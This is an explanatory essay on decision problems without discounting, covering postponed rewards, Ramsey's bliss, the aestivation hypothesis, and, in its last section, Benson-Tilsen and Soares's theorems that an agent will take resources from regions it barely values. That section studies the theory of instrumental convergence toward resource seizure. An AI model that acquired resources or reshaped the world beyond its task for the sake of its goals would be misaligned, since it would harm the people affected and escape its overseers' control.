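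Zero-cost cycles also cause problems when the agent must reach a goal at the lowest cost. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) allows these cycles, as well as cycles that yield a net gain. The lowest achievable cost may then not satisfy Bellman's equation, and a policy that never reaches the goal may be optimal.

### Learning a policy without discounting

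The jump from 1 to 0 is also a problem for learning. Policy gradient methods change an agent's action probabilities in small steps, each in the direction that raises the expected total. They rely on the total changing smoothly with the probabilities, and most proofs that they work assume γ below 1. Lee and Ryu study γ = 1. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the positive rewards and the negative rewards each have a finite expected sum under every policy.

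Their own example shows that these assumptions do not prevent jumps. It combines the waiting problem with a mirror image, in which the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or move for a reward of −1. Staying forever is optimal and gives a total of 0. But an agent that moves with any positive probability is certain to move eventually, so its total is −1. The total therefore jumps at the best policy, rather than at the worst one as in the waiting problem.

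To restore convergence, Lee and Ryu consider only policies that give every action a positive probability. Neural networks that choose actions through a softmax function have this property automatically, because softmax turns any list of scores into positive probabilities. Under all such policies, the agent eventually leaves the same states for good. Only those states contribute to the total, which now varies continuously with the action probabilities.

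The usual formula for the gradient weights each state by a discounted count of visits. This doesn't work at γ = 1, because the agent visits some states infinitely often. Lee and Ryu instead count only visits to states that the agent eventually leaves for good. They prove that after k updates of the natural policy gradient, a common variant, the policy's total utility is below the best total that these policies can approach by at most a constant times 1/k.

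If no reward is negative, that limit is the true optimum. But with the costly move, every policy they consider is worth −1, so the method can't approach the optimal value of 0. In their tests on two small grid worlds with non-negative rewards, the natural policy gradient reached the optimum. A simpler method that keeps every probability above a fixed floor fell short, but came closer when the floor was lower.

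This guarantee covers how much the agent earns but not how soon. In the waiting problem, the total is 1 for every p above zero, so the gradient is zero and further training does not make the agent take the prize earlier.

### Always a better time to stop

With infinitely many states, there may be no best policy. Suppose that at step n an agent can stop and receive n/(n + 1), or continue and receive nothing at that step. Stopping at steps 1, 2 and 3 is worth 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and never stopping is worth 0. The values approach 1, but no policy attains it. Choosing the step at random does not help, because a weighted average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. This problem satisfies Legg and Hutter's limit, so bounding the total does not guarantee a best policy.

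The optimality equation is now V(n) = max(n/(n + 1), V(n + 1)). The agent can get arbitrarily close to 1 from any step, so V(n) = 1 for every n. Stopping always yields less than 1, so continuing is the only conserving action. But an agent that continues at every step gets 0, the worst possible result.

Discounting restores a best policy, which is to stop at the first step n for which n + 1 is at least 1/√(1 − γ). This is step 3 for γ = 0.9, step 31 for γ = 0.999 and step 316 for γ = 0.99999. The best step keeps getting later as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. The overtaking criterion gives no best policy either, because stopping one step later is always better. The average criterion is useless here because every policy has average reward 0, so all of them count as best, including never stopping.

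The same failure can occur with only three states if there are infinitely many actions. In an example of Hordijk's, a waiting agent chooses, at each step, the probability a of winning a prize worth 1 and the probability b of winning a prize worth 2, with b at most √a. Either prize ends the process, and if neither arrives, the agent chooses again. If it always chooses the same pair, its expected total is (a + 2b)/(a + b). This is about 1.91 for a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, and 1.99 for a = 0.0001 and b = 0.01. The agent can get closer to 2 by making both probabilities smaller, but if it sets them to zero, it waits forever and gets nothing.

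Again, a best policy may not exist when the agent can wait without losing utility. For models with finitely many states, Hordijk proves that a best policy exists if the available actions form a closed and bounded set, the utilities meet a mild continuity condition, and no action ever has a utility of exactly zero.

### Ever Better Wine

The philosopher John Pollock described a problem in which no option is best in "How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?" (1983). An immortal person owns a bottle of Ever Better Wine, which improves with every day it ages. Whatever day they choose to drink it, a later day would have been better, but if they always wait, they never drink it. A principle that tells them to choose the option with the highest expected value therefore gives no answer.

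One reply is that the owner faces a dilemma in which every choice is irrational. This follows if a rational choice must be at least as good as every alternative. But this reply doesn't distinguish drinking the wine after a thousand years from never drinking it, although the first is plainly better.

A more useful reply is to accept an ε-optimal policy, one whose value is within a chosen margin ε of the best value that the agent can approach. Stopping at step n falls short of 1 by 1/(n + 1), so with ε = 0.01, stopping at any fixed step from 99 onwards is acceptable. This is a form of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough.

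One objection to ε-optimality is that nothing in the problem determines ε. A smaller margin is always available and always better, so there is no best ε, just as there is no best policy. This matters less in practice, because even a tiny penalty for waiting determines when to stop. If each step reduces the reward by 0.0001, the agent should stop at step 99, because each later step would gain less than that. A more serious limitation is that ε-optimality requires a finite upper bound on the achievable value. If the wine's quality grows without bound, waiting longer can always improve it by more than any chosen ε, and the owner can only decide what quality would be good enough.

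Even an agent with a sensible margin may not carry out its plan. Suppose it plans to stop at step 99. When it gets there, it can earn about 0.0001 more by stopping at step 100 instead. At step 100, it faces the same choice between stopping and waiting until step 101.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discuss the value of commitment in such cases in "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" (2004). In one puzzle, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices, and Eve decides whether to eat each one. She wants as many as possible, but if she eats infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden, which is far worse than missing some apple. Whatever she does with the other slices, she does better by eating any given slice, because one more slice can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. So she eats them all and is expelled. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne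 hold that none of her individual decisions is irrational. If Eve can bind herself in advance, she should commit to some large finite number of slices, although a larger number would always be better. If she can't, she may be perfectly rational and still be expelled.

The wine is slightly different, because whether to wait today depends on what its owner will do later. They should wait if they will drink it on some later day, but if they never will, they should drink it now. Without binding, no plan is sensible on every day. If one were, waiting on any day n would be worth at least as much as drinking on day n + 1, which is worth more than drinking on day n. The owner should therefore wait every day, but then they never drink the wine and waiting is worth nothing. Binding avoids this contradiction by removing the later choices. The owner must still pick a day, and for that they need something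 like ε.

### Gains and costs in infinite models

Infinite models behave differently depending on whether utilities are gains (never negative) or costs. For gains, David Blackwell asked in 1967 how close an agent can come to the best value with a stationary policy, one that chooses actions based only on the present state. Peerzada (2024), in a critique that shares the title of Blackwell's article, *Positive Dynamic Programming*, writes that the main theorem establishes that near-optimal stationary policies exist, in a weak sense, when the best value is bounded.

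Ornstein (1969), in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies*, proved a stronger result for models whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the best values are finite, then for any ε > 0 some stationary policy achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best value from every state. In the stopping problem, the policy of stopping as soon as the step number is at least 99 achieves at least 99% of the best value from every starting step.

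Ornstein's guarantee limits the loss to a fraction of the best value because a stationary policy cannot always keep the loss below a chosen fixed amount. Suppose an agent at level n can stop for 2ⁿ − 1, or gamble on an even chance of reaching level n + 1 and otherwise end with nothing. If it plans to gamble k times and then stop, its expected total is 2ⁿ − 2⁻ᵏ, which approaches 2ⁿ as k grows but never reaches it. A stationary policy that picks a definite action at each level must stop at some level to earn anything, and an agent that starts at that level falls short of 2ⁿ by exactly 1. A higher stopping level makes this loss as small a fraction of the best value as one likes. At level 10, it is 1 part in 1,024.

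Later work extended these results to models with uncountably many states. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, proved that for any fraction below 1, some stationary policy achieves that fraction of the best value, except on a set of starting states with probability zero. Blackwell also showed that in a model with countably many states and non-negative utilities, if any policy is optimal, then some stationary policy is. Orkin (1974), in *On Stationary Policies*, extended that theorem, again except on a set of starting states with probability zero.

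Strauch (1966), in *Negative dynamic programming*, developed the theory for utilities that are never positive. Waiting at zero utility does no harm here, because the agent has no positive utility to miss. Every conserving policy is optimal, even with infinitely many states. After n steps of a conserving policy, the expected running total plus the expected value still available equals the best value V. The value still available is never positive, so the expected running total is at least V. This holds for every n, so the policy's expected total is also at least V. If each state has finitely many actions, one of them always attains the maximum in the optimality equation, so a conserving policy exists and is optimal.

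Ornstein's theorem has no counterpart for losses when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose an agent must pay a fee every day and may choose any positive amount. By paying ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on, it loses only ε in total, and it can make ε as small as it likes but not zero. A stationary policy pays the same fee every day, because the state never changes, so its losses grow without limit. Every near-optimal policy therefore has to keep track of the day.

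When gains and costs occur together, a best policy exists if late gains are small enough. Dufour and Genadot (2017) prove this for very general sets of states and actions in *On the expected total reward with unbounded returns for Markov decision processes*. Besides continuity conditions, they require that the largest expected gain any policy can achieve after step n shrink to zero as n grows. Discounted problems with bounded utilities meet this requirement, but the stopping problem does not, because for every n some policy has an expected gain of almost 1 after step n. The requirement is not necessary, since the waiting problem also violates it and still has a best policy.

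### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the agent has always known the present state, but Boutilier and colleagues' office robot often doesn't. It can check for mail only in the mail room, and even there its sensors sometimes miss mail that is available. A partially observable MDP models such cases by giving the agent signals that may not identify the state.

An agent that reacts only to its current signal may have no best policy even with two states. Suppose there are two rooms that look identical, and in either room the agent can stay or cross to the other. Staying in room B earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The agent starts in room A and has no memory, so it can choose only the probability p of crossing at each step. If p is above zero, it spends half its time in each room and its average utility is (1 − p)/2. This is 0.45 for p = 0.1 and 0.495 for p = 0.01, so a smaller positive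 p is always better. But at p = 0 the agent never leaves room A and its average is 0, so no value of p is best.

Montúfar and Rauh (2017), in *Geometry of Policy Improvement*, explain when this can happen. For agents without memory in finite models, the discounted value changes continuously with the action probabilities, so some policy always attains the maximum. With γ = 0.9, for example, the best p in the two rooms is about 0.19. Average utility is guaranteed to have a maximum if every policy can lead from any state to any other and none makes the process periodic. The two rooms do not meet this condition at p = 0.

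With memory, the agent could solve the two-room problem by crossing once and then staying, but some problems have no best policy even with memory. An agent that remembers everything can treat its probability distribution over states as the state, but there are usually infinitely many such distributions, so the theorem for finite models no longer applies. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* constructs, for any ε > 0, a single strategy that is ε-optimal for every γ close enough to 1 and over every long enough finite horizon. It also gives an example with no exactly Blackwell-optimal strategy.

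No computer program can decide, for every finite model with partial observation, whether some policy has an undiscounted total utility above a given threshold. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in 1999 using probabilistic finite automata, which read a string of symbols and move at random among finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on each symbol. Earlier work had shown that no program can always decide whether some string leaves such an automaton in an accepting state with probability above a threshold.

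To turn this into a decision problem, let each symbol be an action and let the agent observe nothing, so its plan is a string. When the agent declares it has finished, it receives 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. A plan's expected total is the probability that the automaton accepts the string, so a program that could answer the question about policies could also answer the one about strings.

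Madani, Hanks and Condon proved similar results for average utility and for discounted totals. A program can still approximate the best discounted value by searching the finitely many plans up to some late date, because later steps can change the total only slightly. For undiscounted totals, even approximation is impossible in general, because no program can always determine whether the agent's best achievable chance of success is close to 1 or close to 0.

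## Why might an agent that never discounts keep postponing its reward?

Ever Better Wine has no best day for drinking because it keeps improving with age, and much the same is true of savings. On the original farm, sowing added one sack to the barn, however many were already there. Suppose instead that each sack the farmer sows yields g sacks at the next harvest, with g = 1.05, so the stock grows by 5% a season. Suppose also that utility is linear, so eating a hundred sacks in one season is worth a hundred times as much as eating one.

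A farmer who starts with s sacks and eats them all at step T gets a total utility of s × gᵀ. For 100 sacks, this is 100 at step 0, about 163 at step 10 and about 13,150 at step 100. Waiting longer always increases the total, so no step is best, but a farmer who waits forever gets nothing. Eating a little at a time doesn't help, because each sack grows independently and is always worth more later. There is no ε-optimal policy either, because the total has no upper limit to approach.

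Koopmans named this problem "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge" in a 1967 text quoted in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell, 2005). He found it in a model where the population keeps growing and people get less and less from extra consumption, so the paradox doesn't require linear utility.

A fixed horizon removes the problem but is a poor guide to an endless future. With N seasons, the farmer sows until the last one and then eats everything. As N grows, the meal comes later, and in the limit the plan is never to eat, which is the worst plan available. Cai and Nitta prove that, under two conditions, the limit of the best finite plans is optimal by the overtaking criterion. But in their model, unlike on this farm, extra consumption brings less and less utility and a large enough stock stops growing.

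### How much discounting is enough?

With a discount factor γ, eating everything after T seasons is worth s(γg)ᵀ, so waiting increases the value only if γg is above 1. For γ = 0.95, γg is 0.9975. Each season of delay loses 0.25% of the value, so the farmer should eat everything immediately. For γ = 0.96, γg is 1.008. Each season of delay adds 0.8%, so again there is no best policy. At γ = 1/1.05, or about 0.952, every finite date is equally good.

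Discounting therefore resolves the paradox only if it reduces the value of future rewards faster than waiting increases their size. If the crop doubled every season, γ would have to be below 1/2. Once γ is low enough, the farmer switches abruptly from always having a reason to wait to eating the whole stock immediately.

### What diminishing returns change

A farmer who has already eaten ten sacks in a season probably gets little from an eleventh. A standard way to represent this is logarithmic utility, where eating c sacks in a season is worth ln c. Doubling the amount eaten in a season then always adds the same utility. Eating nothing is infinitely bad, so the farmer can't save everything for a single feast.

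To find the best policy with γ below 1, let W be the number of sacks in the barn before the meal. If W were 1% larger, the farmer could eat 1% more in every season. This would add about 0.01 to the utility of each season, and 0.01/(1 − γ) to the discounted total. The best achievable value must therefore have the form A + ln W/(1 − γ), where A doesn't depend on W. The farmer eats c and sows W − c, so the best c maximises

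ln c + γ ln(W − c)/(1 − γ),

leaving out terms that c does not affect. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/c = γ/[(1 − γ)(W − c)], and solving for c gives c = (1 − γ)W. The farmer eats the share 1 − γ of the stock each season, however fast it grows.

| γ | Linear utility: 100 sacks eaten now | Linear utility: the same sacks after 100 seasons | Logarithmic utility: best share to eat each season |
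|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 78 | 5% |
| 0.96 | 100 | 222 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4,813 | 1% |
| 1 | 100 | 13,150 | none is best |

With logarithmic utility, a best policy exists for every γ below 1, and nothing abrupt happens at 0.952. The stock is multiplied by γg each season, so it slowly shrinks for γ = 0.95 and slowly grows for γ = 0.96. But as γ approaches 1, the share of the stock eaten each season approaches zero, so the limiting policy is again never to eat.

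At γ = 1, a farmer who eats a smaller share of the stock each season always has the higher running total of utility eventually. Suppose one farmer eats 5% each season and another eats 1%. The second farmer starts with meals a fifth the size, but has the larger meals from the 41st season and the higher running total from the 80th. A farmer who eats 0.1% would later overtake both.

Varying the share over time does not produce a best policy either. A sack that the farmer saves for the next season becomes g sacks, so a best plan has to satisfy

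u(cₜ) = g × u(cₜ₊₁),

where u(c) is marginal utility, the utility that a little more food adds. Otherwise the farmer could gain by shifting some food between the two seasons. For logarithmic utility u(c) = 1/c, so the meals must grow by the factor g every season. To eat c₀ × gᵗ sacks at step t, the farmer must set aside c₀ sacks at the start. Doing so for infinitely many seasons would require an infinite barn.

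### Ramsey's bliss

Undiscounted problems of this kind can have a solution if utility has a ceiling. In his 1928 paper on saving, Ramsey assumed that economic causes can never raise a community's rate of enjoyment above some finite level, and he called the highest attainable level "bliss". The community may reach bliss or only approach it forever. Adding up utility gives an infinite total, so Ramsey looked for the plan that minimizes the total amount by which utility falls short of bliss. Any plan with a finite total shortfall is infinitely better than one that stays a fixed distance below bliss.

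Suppose eating c sacks of grain gives the farmer utility −1/c, which rises towards a bliss level of 0 as meals get larger. Marginal utility is then 1/c², so the condition for a best plan requires meals to grow by a factor of √g, or about 2.5%, each season. Stored grain grows by 5%, so each later meal needs less grain set aside today than the one before it, and the initial stock can cover them all. Each season the farmer eats a share 1 − 1/√g of the stock, about 2.4%. Starting from 100 sacks, the total shortfall from bliss over all time is about 17.2. A best policy therefore exists without discounting, although the stock grows without limit.

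Ramsey's general rule is that the rate of saving times the marginal utility of consumption should equal bliss minus the present rate of utility. He illustrated it with invented figures for a family:

| Yearly spending | Total utility |
|---|---|
| £150 | 2 |
| £200 | 3 |
| £300 | 4 |
| £500 | 5 |
| £1,000 | 6 |
| £2,000 | 7 |
| £5,000 | 8 (bliss) |

According to the rule, a family with an income of £500 should spend about £200 and save about £300. John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a short argument for the rule, which can be applied to this family. When it spends £200 a year, its utility is 3, which is 5 below bliss. If it spends one more pound this year, it saves one pound less and reaches every later stage 1/300 of a year late. It therefore loses 5 × 1/300, or 1/60, in utility. Ramsey's estimate of the marginal utility of a pound at this level of spending, from a parabola fitted to the first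 three rows, is also 1/60, so the family gains nothing by spending either more or less.

Ramsey acknowledged that this is far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. He also found it remarkable that the interest rate does not appear in the rule, except where it affects what bliss is. Keynes's argument shows why, because it compares spending a pound with the delay it causes, without considering how much the pound would have earned. If the community does discount and the interest rate is constant, the proportion of income it should save depends on the ratio of the discount rate to the interest rate.

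Besides the ceiling, the result assumes that population, tastes and technology stay fixed, except for improvements that result from accumulation, and that no later generation selfishly consumes the savings. Ramsey thought the most serious omission was the possibility that wars and earthquakes would destroy the savings. This weakens the case for saving so much, because people who follow the rule give up consumption for a future they may never reach.

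Ramsey also considered a person who lives for a fixed number of years and wants to leave a certain sum to heirs. If the life is long enough, the person saves at first and later draws the savings down, which he called "splashing". A mortal saver eventually spends the savings because, after some point, there is no later year to save for.

### Growth with a rising population

Ramsey's paper attracted little interest at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* attributes this to the Great Depression, when economists were concerned with unemployment. Koopmans returned to the problem in the 1960s with a model in which the population grows at a constant rate and each additional unit of capital per worker adds less to output than the last.

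In this model the natural replacement for bliss is the golden rule, the highest consumption per head that the economy can sustain forever. Suppose that capital of k per head produces √k per head each year and the population grows by 2% a year. To keep capital per head constant, people must invest 0.02k per head each year to equip the added population. With k = 400, output is 20 and investment is 8, leaving 12 to consume. With k = 900, output is 30 and investment is 18, again leaving 12. Consumption is highest at k = 625, where it is 12.5. Beyond this point, extra capital requires more investment to maintain than it adds to output.

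Koopmans counted utility per head, gave every year equal weight, and measured each year's shortfall from golden-rule utility. He proved that a best path exists and leads steadily to the golden rule. Any path whose total shortfall doesn't converge is infinitely worse. He also examined positive discount rates and negative ones, which give later years more weight than earlier ones, and found that zero is the smallest rate for which a best path exists.

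To see why zero is the limit for the discount rate, suppose that at the golden rule everyone gives up a little consumption and invests it. The extra capital earns 2% a year, the same as population growth, so reinvesting the earnings keeps the extra capital per head constant. Whenever people consume it, each gets back about as much as each original saver gave up. At a zero rate this isn't worth doing, since it only moves consumption from one year to another. At any negative rate, the later consumption counts for more, and the longer people wait, the more it counts.

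When the population is growing, a planner who weights every person equally, rather than every year, needs a negative discount rate. If the population grows by 2% a year, twice as many people can share in the splurge after 35 years and four times as many after 70. Each person gets the same small gain, so diminishing returns do not offset the growing numbers. Waiting longer is therefore always better, and the planner never takes the splurge.

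Koopmans called the result at a zero discount rate a "close escape for virtue", because the planner avoids discriminating against later generations only by ignoring each generation's size. He concluded that an endless future places "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows that giving all persons equal weight leaves no best plan in this model. Someone can accept the theorem and still hold that all persons deserve equal weight.

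Shiell proposes keeping the equal weights but restricting the planner to plans in which consumption never falls. This rules out saving for a later splurge, because consumption would have to fall afterwards. In the best remaining plan, consumption rises steadily to the golden-rule amount. Shiell describes this as a contract in which early generations save and later ones agree to consume no more than that amount. A best plan then exists, but the Pareto condition no longer holds, because more consumption for some people does not always count as better.

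Koopmans's result that a best policy exists without discounting depends on diminishing returns to both capital and consumption. On the farm, grain grows by 5% however much the barn holds, so no stock of grain maximizes sustainable consumption (there is no golden rule), and logarithmic utility alone does not produce a best policy.

### A golden rule without a best path

A best path may not exist even when the golden rule is unique. Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016), in *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time*, construct an economy with two kinds of capital good and one consumption good. Each of the three goods can be made in only one way, using fixed proportions of capital and labour, and utility is linear. At the golden rule, the economy produces 2/9 of a unit of the consumption good per unit of time.

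If the economy starts near the golden rule and always uses all its capital and labour, the stocks of the two capital goods circle around their golden-rule levels forever, and consumption rises and falls around 2/9. This circling is optimal for any small positive discount rate, but Fabbri and colleagues show that at a zero rate, no path starting near the golden rule is optimal by the overtaking criterion.

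The difficulty in this economy comes from fluctuating consumption, not postponed consumption. Consumption averages exactly 2/9 over each cycle, so a path that keeps cycling and one that moves to the golden rule and stays there can repeatedly overtake each other in total utility to date, much as the alternating stream and the zero stream do. Strictly diminishing returns to consumption would end this alternation, because steady consumption would then be worth more than fluctuating consumption with the same average.

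Weakly maximal paths, which no rival eventually beats by a fixed margin, do exist, and staying at the golden rule is one. The example confirms William Brock and Alain Haurie's 1976 conjecture that, in continuous time, this failure can happen with two capital goods but not with one. In discrete time, one is enough.

### Waiting for a colder universe

The farm's grain could not grow by 5% forever, because the matter within reach is finite. Waiting can still be worthwhile with a fixed stock if the stock becomes more useful over time. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that energy is such a stock for a civilisation that wants to perform as much computation as possible.

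The argument starts from Landauer's principle: erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can in principle carry out most operations reversibly, without using this energy, but it must erase bits to correct errors and create blank memory. It can erase more bits with the same energy if it releases its heat into colder surroundings.

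The background radiation is about 3 degrees above absolute zero. Its temperature falls exponentially as the universe expands, and will reach a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in about 1.4 trillion years. A unit of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The energy in the Earth's mass alone would then support more computation than burning the whole observable universe would now.

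Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest that early civilisations may have spread out, gathered resources and gone dormant until the universe is colder. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, and offer it as one answer to Fermi's question of why we see no aliens.

Without a floor on the temperature, a civilisation could always gain by waiting longer to spend its energy. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the floor avoids this problem, the postponed splurge. But the floor does not determine how fast to spend the energy afterwards. Computing produces heat, which warms the civilisation and makes each erasure require more energy. While this heat sets the temperature, spending energy 10,000 times more slowly allows about ten times as many erasures. In their formula, spending more slowly is always at least slightly better, so no positive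 rate is best. Decay finally sets a deadline, because processes such as the possible decay of protons would destroy the computers.

Waiting also makes sense only if the civilisation is extremely safe. A gain of 10³⁰ over 1.4 trillion years is a growth rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. If the civilisation values computation linearly, a yearly chance of destruction above roughly one in 20 billion makes waiting a mistake. In response to worries about discounting, Sandberg and colleagues argue that a mature civilisation would have reduced its risks to a minimum, and that it could hibernate and experience the wait as an instant. Hibernation would deal with impatience, but an asteroid or a rival civilisation could still strike during it.

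A civilisation can't postpone gathering resources in the same way. The accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so a civilisation that sets out earlier can reach more of them. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that one expanding at 99% of the speed of light could reach almost 70,000 times as much mass as a single supercluster contains. Under their assumptions, a patient civilisation would gather resources early and wait until much later to use them.

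### Why the wait may be unnecessary

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept that erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings but deny that energy is the resource to count. Erasure moves entropy, or disorder, out of the computer's memory. That entropy can go into the background radiation, but the present universe is also full of other systems that could absorb it. The amount they can still absorb is called negentropy, and one bit of it is enough to erase one bit of error at any temperature.

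For example, suppose a civilisation controls two bodies, one hot and one cold. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasures and move the entropy into the colder body until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits the civilisation can erase depends on the difference between the bodies' entropy at the start and at the end. The background radiation doesn't affect this number, so the civilisation can erase as many bits now as it could a trillion years from now.

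The civilisation gets one erasure from each bit of negentropy no matter when it uses the bit, so in the farm's terms the stock has stopped growing (g = 1). An agent that doesn't discount therefore has no reason to wait, and one that discounts at all should compute at once.

Bennett and colleagues find that a civilisation gains by waiting only after it has taken control of all accessible matter and exhausted every temperature difference within it. Suppose all that matter is at 300 degrees above absolute zero. If the civilisation runs an engine between the matter and background radiation at 3 degrees, it can erase about 94 units of information, where one unit is the matter's heat capacity divided by k ln 2. If it waits until the radiation is at 0.3 degrees, it can erase about 992. A civilisation that uses up the difference at 3 degrees can't make up the shortfall by running the engine again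 as the radiation cools. Running it after every 1% fall in temperature from 3 to 0.3 degrees adds only about 0.01 units in total.

This objection is strong because it follows from basic thermodynamics, and Bennett and colleagues report that Sandberg confirmed that their summary of the original argument was fair. Their own model also simplifies by treating the background radiation as an unlimited store for heat. They warn that if the accessible part is finite, both the original argument and their rebuttal may fail. They also note that real computers lose some negentropy to friction, and more when they run faster, which gives a civilisation a reason to compute slowly even if it has no reason to delay starting.

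The rebuttal does not weaken the incentive to gather resources. A civilisation can use even inert matter to build insulated containers that trap some of the background radiation. It can then put entropy into the trapped radiation and still be able to reverse the process later, which it could not do once the entropy had escaped into open space. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is another reason to take control of as much of it as possible, including matter that could do no useful work by itself.

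## What do Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove about seizing resources?

A civilisation that wants to compute has a reason to gather matter. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued more generally that almost any sufficiently capable artificial agent would try to amass resources, because resources help with nearly every goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the informal argument into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI.

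Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about when an agent takes resources from a part of the universe it cares little or nothing about. The agent's utility depends only on the final state, so it neither discounts nor adds up utility over time.

### A universe divided into regions

The universe consists of n regions, each of which is always in one of finitely many states. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region. A region's present state and the action chosen there completely determine its next state, so transitions are not random and no region directly changes the state of another.

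Regions affect each other only through the agent's pool of resources. At each step the agent divides the pool among the regions and may hold some of it back. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. A second rule specifies which resources come back afterwards, and these join the ones it held back to form the next pool. Resources can be energy, matter, machines or techniques. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest modeling space travel by having the agent's actions in a distant region do nothing until it has obtained and spent the right resources.

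One action, called HALT, is always available in every region and requires no resources. A strategy lists the agent's actions and allocations, and it must end with HALT in every region. Every history is therefore finite. The agent has a utility function for each region and adds these up across regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The value of a history is the value of U in its final state. U is a sum over regions, not over time steps, so a region that flourishes for a million steps but is in ruins at the end counts as ruined. Resources left in the pool at the end add nothing to U.

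The agent follows a strategy with the highest value. Such a strategy always exists, because the agent can reach only finitely many final states and one of them must be at least as good as the rest. The problem of Ever Better Wine therefore can't arise, even if the agent may put off HALT for as long as it likes.

For example, suppose one region is a river crossing and another is a forest of ten trees. The agent starts with a saw and no timber. Felling a tree requires the saw, which the agent keeps, and yields one log. Building a bridge uses up one log. The agent's utility is 1 if a bridge stands at the end and 0 otherwise. If the agent fells one tree, builds the bridge and halts, the history ends with a bridge and nine trees and has utility 1.

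### Cheap lunches

An agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region. The bridge builder is indifferent to the forest, so it acts there only to further its goals elsewhere.

An action is null if it produces no resources beyond those the agent allocated to it. Inspecting a tree is null, and so is breaking a saw on it. Felling a tree is non-null because it produces a log.

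A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action returns all the resources it uses and at least one action yields something new. Felling a tree with a saw that never wears out is a cheap lunch. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources at all, such as gathering fallen branches. A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy holds back or allocates to the same region. Felling the tree is incompatible with a strategy that uses the saw at the river on the same day.

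Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate cheap lunches with solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. Strictly, this example meets their definition only if a single time step is long enough to include both, because the step that uses the energy must also return it. Sowing on the original farm qualifies because the harvest arrives within the same step.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue informally that resources are "never detrimental" because they can only give an agent more freedom of action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this more carefully. New options can't lower the best value the agent can reach if all the old options remain available, with the same value and no new drawbacks. In practice, acquiring resources takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model excludes most of these problems. A "cheap lunch"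 returns all the resources it borrows, compatibility prevents it from competing with the agent's other plans, and an indifferent agent doesn't care what happens to the region. Delay doesn't reduce value because only the final state counts.

### Three theorems

By Theorem 1, if the agent is indifferent to a region and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal strategy, then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action in that region.

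The proof starts with an optimal strategy. If it already includes a non-null action in the region, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the agent can replace its null actions there with the cheap lunch and leave everything else as it was. The null actions added nothing to the pool, and the cheap lunch returns all it uses, so at every step the agent has at least the resources it had under the original strategy. It can therefore still carry out the rest of that strategy. All the other regions end in the same states, and the agent doesn't care how this one ends, so the new strategy is also optimal.

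If the bridge is already standing, leaving the forest alone is optimal, but so is felling one tree or all ten. Theorem 1 shows only that the agent's indifference to the forest doesn't guarantee that it will leave the trees standing. It gives no reason to expect the agent to fell any. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so when there is one, the result holds whatever the agent wants elsewhere.

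Theorem 2 adds the assumption that the resources are useful. Suppose some plan for the other regions is worth more than the best the agent can achieve across all of them without resources from this one, and a compatible cheap lunch supplies the extra resources the plan needs in time. If the agent is indifferent to this region, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in it.

The proof compares two kinds of strategy. A strategy with only null actions in the region gains no resources from it, so it achieves a utility of at most u elsewhere. A strategy that combines the cheap lunch with the better plan achieves more than u elsewhere. The region itself contributes the same utility in both cases, so a strategy that takes nothing from it can't be optimal. If the bridge is missing, for example, u is 0 and a log raises the value to 1, so every optimal strategy cuts down at least one tree.

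Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If the plan for the other regions is worth more than u + Δ, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in the region. Even if taking the resources turned the region from its best state into its worst, the agent would lose Δ there and gain more than Δ elsewhere.

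Suppose the bridge is missing and the agent also values each tree left standing at the end:

| Value of each tree | Δ for the forest | Does the theorem guarantee felling? | Optimal strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | fell at least one tree and build |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | yes | fell one tree and build |
| 0.3 | 3 | no | fell one tree and build |
| 2 | 20 | no | leave the forest alone |

When each tree is worth 0.3, the theorem doesn't apply because Δ includes the loss of the whole forest. The agent still cuts down a tree, since the bridge takes only one. Theorem 3 therefore gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for taking resources.

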